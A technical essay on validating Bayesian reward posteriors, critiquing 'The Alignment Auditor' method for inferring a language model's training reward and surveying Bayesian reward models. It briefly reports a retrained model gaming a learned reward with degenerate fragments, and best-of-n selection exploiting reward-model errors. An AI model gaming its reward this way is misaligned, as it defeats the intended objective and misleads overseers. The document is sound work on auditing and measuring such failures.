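This check finds coding mistakes and sampler failures. It can't reveal a wrong choice model, because the simulated expert follows the assumed one exactly. Simulating from one choice model and fitting another shows how much a wrong choice model could distort the results. The check also applies only to quantities the data determine. In the two-state example with rewards x and y, the data don't determine x + y, so no posterior should recover its true value.

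### Coverage over many simulated experts

Coverage needs many simulated experts. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, called simulation-based calibration checking:

1. Draw a model from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations from that model.
3. Compute the posterior and draw samples from it.
4. For each quantity of interest, record the fraction of samples that fall below the true value.
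5. Repeat many times. If the posterior is right, the fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1.

This works because, given the demonstrations, the model that produced them has the same distribution as a sample from the correct posterior. When the computed posterior is too narrow, the fractions cluster near 0 and 1. For the mean-field approximation to x and y described earlier, about 82 per cent of the fractions for x would fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 10 per cent for a correct posterior. With 100 repetitions, the measured coverage of a 90 per cent interval has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so detecting smaller errors in coverage requires more repetitions.

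A posterior can pass a calibration check for one quantity and fail it for another, so *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) defines passing relative to a chosen test quantity. An approximation that gives x and y their correct variances but omits their correlation passes for x and for y, but its 90 per cent intervals for x + y can contain the true value only 76 per cent of the time. The analyst should test the quantities the decision depends on, including sums and differences.

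A method that ignores the demonstrations and returns the prior also passes this check for every reward, so the gridworld coverage figures for QVIRL were weak evidence. Using the likelihood as the test quantity can detect such a method. Suppose the goal is worth 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the expert makes one choice. The true value has a higher likelihood than the other value 94.5 per cent of the time. A sample from the correct posterior has the higher likelihood equally often, but a sample from the prior has it only half the time.

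These tests all average over true models drawn from the prior. An analyst who wants to guard against an unfavourable true model, such as one with p2 at the edge of its feasible range, should fix that model and repeat the simulation, or report an interval for the whole feasible set. In 500 simulated data sets, *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) found that 95 per cent sets designed to cover the whole feasible set did so close to 95 per cent of the time.

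### Predicting choices the model has not seen

The third check is the first to use real demonstrations. The analyst sets some aside, fits the posterior to the rest and measures the average log-probability it gives to the choices set aside. This often reveals a choice model that is wrong in a way that affects behaviour. For example, the posterior might predict that the expert will pick a1 99 per cent of the time when the expert actually picks it 90 per cent of the time.

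Good predictions are no evidence that the posterior has the right width along flat directions. In the earlier example with three possible goal values, each value fits the same choice frequencies when paired with the right p2. A posterior that is certain of one such pair gets the same predictive score as a posterior that includes all three pairs.

### Comparing prior and posterior along flat directions

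The fourth check, already recommended for methods that compute reward posteriors, covers that gap. The posterior should be as wide as the prior along a flat direction that the prior treats as independent.

When the prior links a flat direction to something the data do determine, the posterior may legitimately move away from the prior along that direction. It should then match the prior restricted to models that fit the data. In the example with three goal values, the analyst can draw many models from the prior and keep those in which a1's advantage is close to 2.85. About 60 per cent of those kept will have a goal worth 5, and the sampler should produce about the same share. In *Bayesian sensitivity analysis for a missing data model* (2023), the posterior of a sensitivity parameter with a deliberately wrong prior shifted slightly as the data grew, and the coverage of the intervals depended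 on how the model was parametrised.

Passing this check means the computation has preserved the prior's uncertainty. The check can't show whether the prior was sensible, because its simulations are drawn from that same prior.

### Trying a transfer task

Only new evidence, such as the result of a transfer task, can test the prior along a flat direction. Before running the task, the analyst should write down the posterior's prediction for the result, with an interval. If the prior is uniform and p2 is limited to 0.69, eight or more successes in ten trials of a2 have a posterior probability of about 6 per cent, so that result would be a mild warning. If the prior is Beta(0.001, 0.001) instead, one success in a single trial has a probability of about one in a thousand.

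Judging whether intervals have the right width takes several tasks, because each task provides only one result. A high score on the new task doesn't show that the width is right, because a policy planned from the posterior mean can score well even when the width is badly wrong.

### How the Alignment Auditor infers a reward

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to infer from a language model's responses what its training rewarded. In the main test, the researchers know the answer because they trained the model themselves to score well with a classifier that detects toxic text. The trained model serves as the expert and the original model as a baseline.

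For each prompt, both models write a continuation of about 20 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The inference has four parts:

- **Reward.** A frozen language model turns each response o into a list of features φ(o), averaged over its tokens. The reward is a weighted sum, θ · φ(o), and only the weights θ are unknown.
- **Prior.** Each weight has an independent normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance.
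- **Likelihood.** The expert's response o⁺ beats the baseline's response o⁻ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])), where α is fixed and plays the role of β.
- **Posterior.** A mean-field Gaussian gives every weight its own mean and variance and no correlations, which tends to make the intervals too narrow.

Treating the expert's response as the winner of every pair is an assumption, because nobody compared the two responses. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a justification. If training maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, then, given one response from each model, the same formula gives the probability that a particular one came from the trained model.

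Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal rounds of 3,000 optimiser steps each, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which for a mean-field Gaussian is the sum of the logs of the variances. It was −196 after one round and −897 after five. They interpret a steady fall as evidence that the data are removing ambiguity about the reward. Yet pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the expert's response gets the higher reward, was 0.760 after one round and 0.752 after five.

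### Why contraction is weak evidence

With this likelihood, the log-determinant falls whatever the data are. At the optimum of the mean-field fit, each weight satisfies

1 / new variance = 1 / old variance + C

where C is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood in that weight. For the paired-comparison formula, C is never negative, whichever response wins. A fit that has converged therefore cannot widen. Bou and colleagues suggest that an expansion would reveal conflicting data, but conflicting data can't cause one unless the optimiser has failed to converge.

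Conflicting data can even produce a narrower posterior than consistent data. One example is a model with a single weight, a prior variance of 1, α = 1, and 40 pairs whose features differ by 1. If the response with the larger feature wins every time, the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian fitted at the posterior's peak, has a variance of 0.29. If that response wins 20 times and loses 20 times, the variance is 0.09. An even split implies a weight near zero, where each comparison is most informative. An auditor who shuffled the winners at random would therefore still see the posterior contract, possibly more than it did with the original winners.

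The log-determinant also adds up the log variances in all directions, so a fall in some can hide the lack of change in others. In the example with x and y, suppose the evidence about the difference becomes five times as strong. The exact log-determinant falls from −5.3 to −6.9, while the variance of the sum stays at 2. The mean-field log-determinant falls from −9.2 to −12.4, and the mean-field variance of the sum wrongly falls too.

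The significance of a fall also depends on the number of weights. If the reported figures are for Llama-3.2-1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 entries, a fall of 701 means a typical weight's variance dropped by about 29 per cent. Dividing the fall by the number of weights would make results easier to compare between models.

### Whether the single round used all the data

Splitting the data into rounds gives exact Bayesian inference no advantage. For two rounds of data, D₁ and D₂,

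p(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | θ) × p(D₁ | θ) × p(θ)

Multiplying the factors in any order, or all at once, gives the same posterior. If the single round used all the pairs, its exact posterior matches the one after five rounds, and the entire gap of 701 comes from the approximation or the optimiser.

Bou and colleagues don't state how much data the single round used. Elsewhere they use "single-round inference" for the posterior after round one, which would mean a fifth of the pairs. But they also report that accuracy rises from round to round, so the first round should have been less accurate than the last, whereas the single round was slightly more accurate. Chance could explain this discrepancy, since each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 test pairs.

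The size of the gap doesn't show whether more data or more optimiser steps caused it. If the prior variance was 1, the log-determinant started at zero and fell about 4.6 times as far in five rounds as in one. Five times as much data could produce that ratio, but so could five times as many optimiser steps on the same data, if 3,000 steps were too few for the variances to converge.

Even if the single round used all the evidence, mean-field updating in rounds can give a different answer, though mainly in the means. For example, let x and y have standard normal priors. The first round provides evidence that y − x is 1, with variance 0.01, and the second provides evidence that x is 1, with variance 1.

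| Method | Mean of x | Mean of y | Variance of x | Variance of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Mean-field, all data at once | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean-field, two rounds | −0.48 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

After the first round, the approximation is already so narrow in x that the second round hardly moves it. It has also lost the correlation between x and y. The widths are the same after one round or two, so a large difference in width on equal data would probably come from unfinished optimisation, in which case the extra contraction contains no information about the reward. The curvature of the paired-comparison likelihood changes with the weights and could also contribute.

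If the single round used a fifth of the pairs, some of the contraction is real, because more data should narrow the posterior in the directions the data can determine. But the log-determinant doesn't show that any flat direction became identified, and accuracy didn't visibly improve as the posterior narrowed. The claim that sequential updating removes ambiguity therefore lacks support either way. Fitting all the pairs at once with 15,000 steps would distinguish the two explanations.

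The flat directions here are the changes to θ that leave the reward difference unchanged in every observed pair. They are easy to find with a singular value decomposition of the feature differences. The fourth check applies to each direction.

### Calibration, planted markers and degenerate text

The Alignment Auditor's predicted probabilities look well calibrated, but Bou and colleagues use Platt scaling in their reliability tests. Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept to labelled data so that the scores match observed frequencies, which can correct overconfidence in the original posterior. The original posterior shows signs of such overconfidence. The median entropy of the pairwise predictions fell from about 0.2 (a probability of 95 per cent) to nearly zero by round three. If those predictions are for the same test pairs, an accuracy of 75 per cent is consistent with good calibration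 only if the more certain half are almost all right and the rest are no better than guesses.

Coverage can't be tested on the real reward, the toxicity classifier, because it is not a weighted sum of the chosen features and so has no true weights for an interval to contain. An auditor could instead draw weights from the prior, simulate winners for the same pairs of responses, and check how often the resulting posterior intervals contain the drawn weights.

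Bou and colleagues also planted irrelevant keywords in prompts and tested whether the posterior could be used to identify the affected responses. They measured this by AUC, the probability that an affected response gets a higher score than an unaffected one, where guessing would give 0.5. The variance of the reward had an AUC of about 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the mean reward, so the variance is useful for flagging unusual text.

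This result may have little to do with the inference, though. Before any training, the variance of a response's reward is the prior variance times the squared length of its feature vector, so the prior alone flags responses with extreme features. The posterior variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, which measures how unusual a response is without using a reward. Reporting the AUC for the prior and for this distance would show what the posterior adds. The test also provides little evidence about shortcuts the reward has already learned. If a keyword had accompanied the expert's responses throughout training, the data would contain plenty of evidence about it, so the posterior variance would be low.

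In the transfer test, Bou and colleagues retrained the original language model to maximise the posterior mean reward from each round. With the round-one reward, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as when they trained on the classifier itself. The test is demanding because training searches for responses that score higher than any in the data, so these results are good evidence that the later mean rewards are usable.

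But the retraining used only the mean, so it doesn't test the width. Beigi and colleagues pass a similar test with a point estimate. Their reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones, and models retrained on them won 48 to 52 per cent of comparisons with the original trained models. A better test of the Alignment Auditor's posterior would be to check whether its round-one variance was high for the fragments. High variance there would have warned the auditor before retraining.

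### Other Bayesian reward models for language models

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) train a reward model on paired comparisons and apply a Laplace approximation to a small set of added weights. They then subtract k times the variance or standard deviation from each response's reward.

To test this, they had a language model write up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and picked the one with the highest learned reward, with or without the penalty. A much larger reward model supplied the training labels, and its scores served as the true rewards. Without the penalty, picking from more responses eventually led to choices that the larger model scored lower. The penalty reduced this decline, so the variance tends to be high where the learned reward is wrong. The test doesn't show that the variance is the right size, because when the penalty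 is k times the standard deviation, halving every standard deviation and doubling k leaves the choices unchanged.

Combining the penalty with an ensemble gave the best results. Yang and colleagues treat the errors of the ensemble's copies as independent, so averaging five equally uncertain copies gives a fifth of one copy's variance. This estimate is too small if the copies share mistakes.

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapts AVRIL, whose variance depends more on a tuning weight than on the number of demonstrations. The learned rewards ranked responses more accurately than a standard model did, for example 74.8 against 67.6 per cent on a helpfulness data set. The experiments measure accuracy and win rates, and training uses the mean reward, so neither tests the posterior's width. *Bayesian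 Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior from a few examples supplied when the reward model is in use. With so few examples the prior matters more, so comparing it with the posterior is especially useful.

Some recent tests check only whether predictions with higher estimated uncertainty tend to have larger errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), for example, measures errors on the half of the predictions with the lowest estimated uncertainty. This kind of test is enough for deciding which responses to send to a person, but a model could pass it even if every interval were ten times too narrow.

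*RewardUQ* tests the bounds themselves by checking whether the observed frequency of a preference falls outside them. Bounds of 0 and 1 would always pass, so it also counts how often a model is both confident and right. It compared two kinds of ensemble, a dropout method and a Bayesian linear model, and none was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more, and methods that kept that model's features fixed did much better when it had already been trained to score responses. Training labels can also affect calibration. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out that the usual loss treats a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference as the same label, and recommends keeping the annotators' confidence.

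The Bayesian linear model in *RewardUQ* is close to the Alignment Auditor's, with a weighted sum of fixed features and a Gaussian prior, but it keeps the correlations between weights. Its precision matrix is

H = Σ wᵢ ΔφᵢΔφᵢᵀ + λI

where Δφᵢ is the feature difference in pair i, λ is the prior precision and wᵢ is at most 1/4. In a direction that no pair reveals, the sum contributes nothing and the variance stays at 1/λ, so this posterior passes the flat-direction check by construction. To save computation, *RewardUQ* sets every wᵢ to 1, which makes the variance at least four times too small in directions where the data dominate. An auditor who computes the posterior once has no need for that shortcut. With 2,048 features, H has about four million entries, which an ordinary laptop can invert in seconds.
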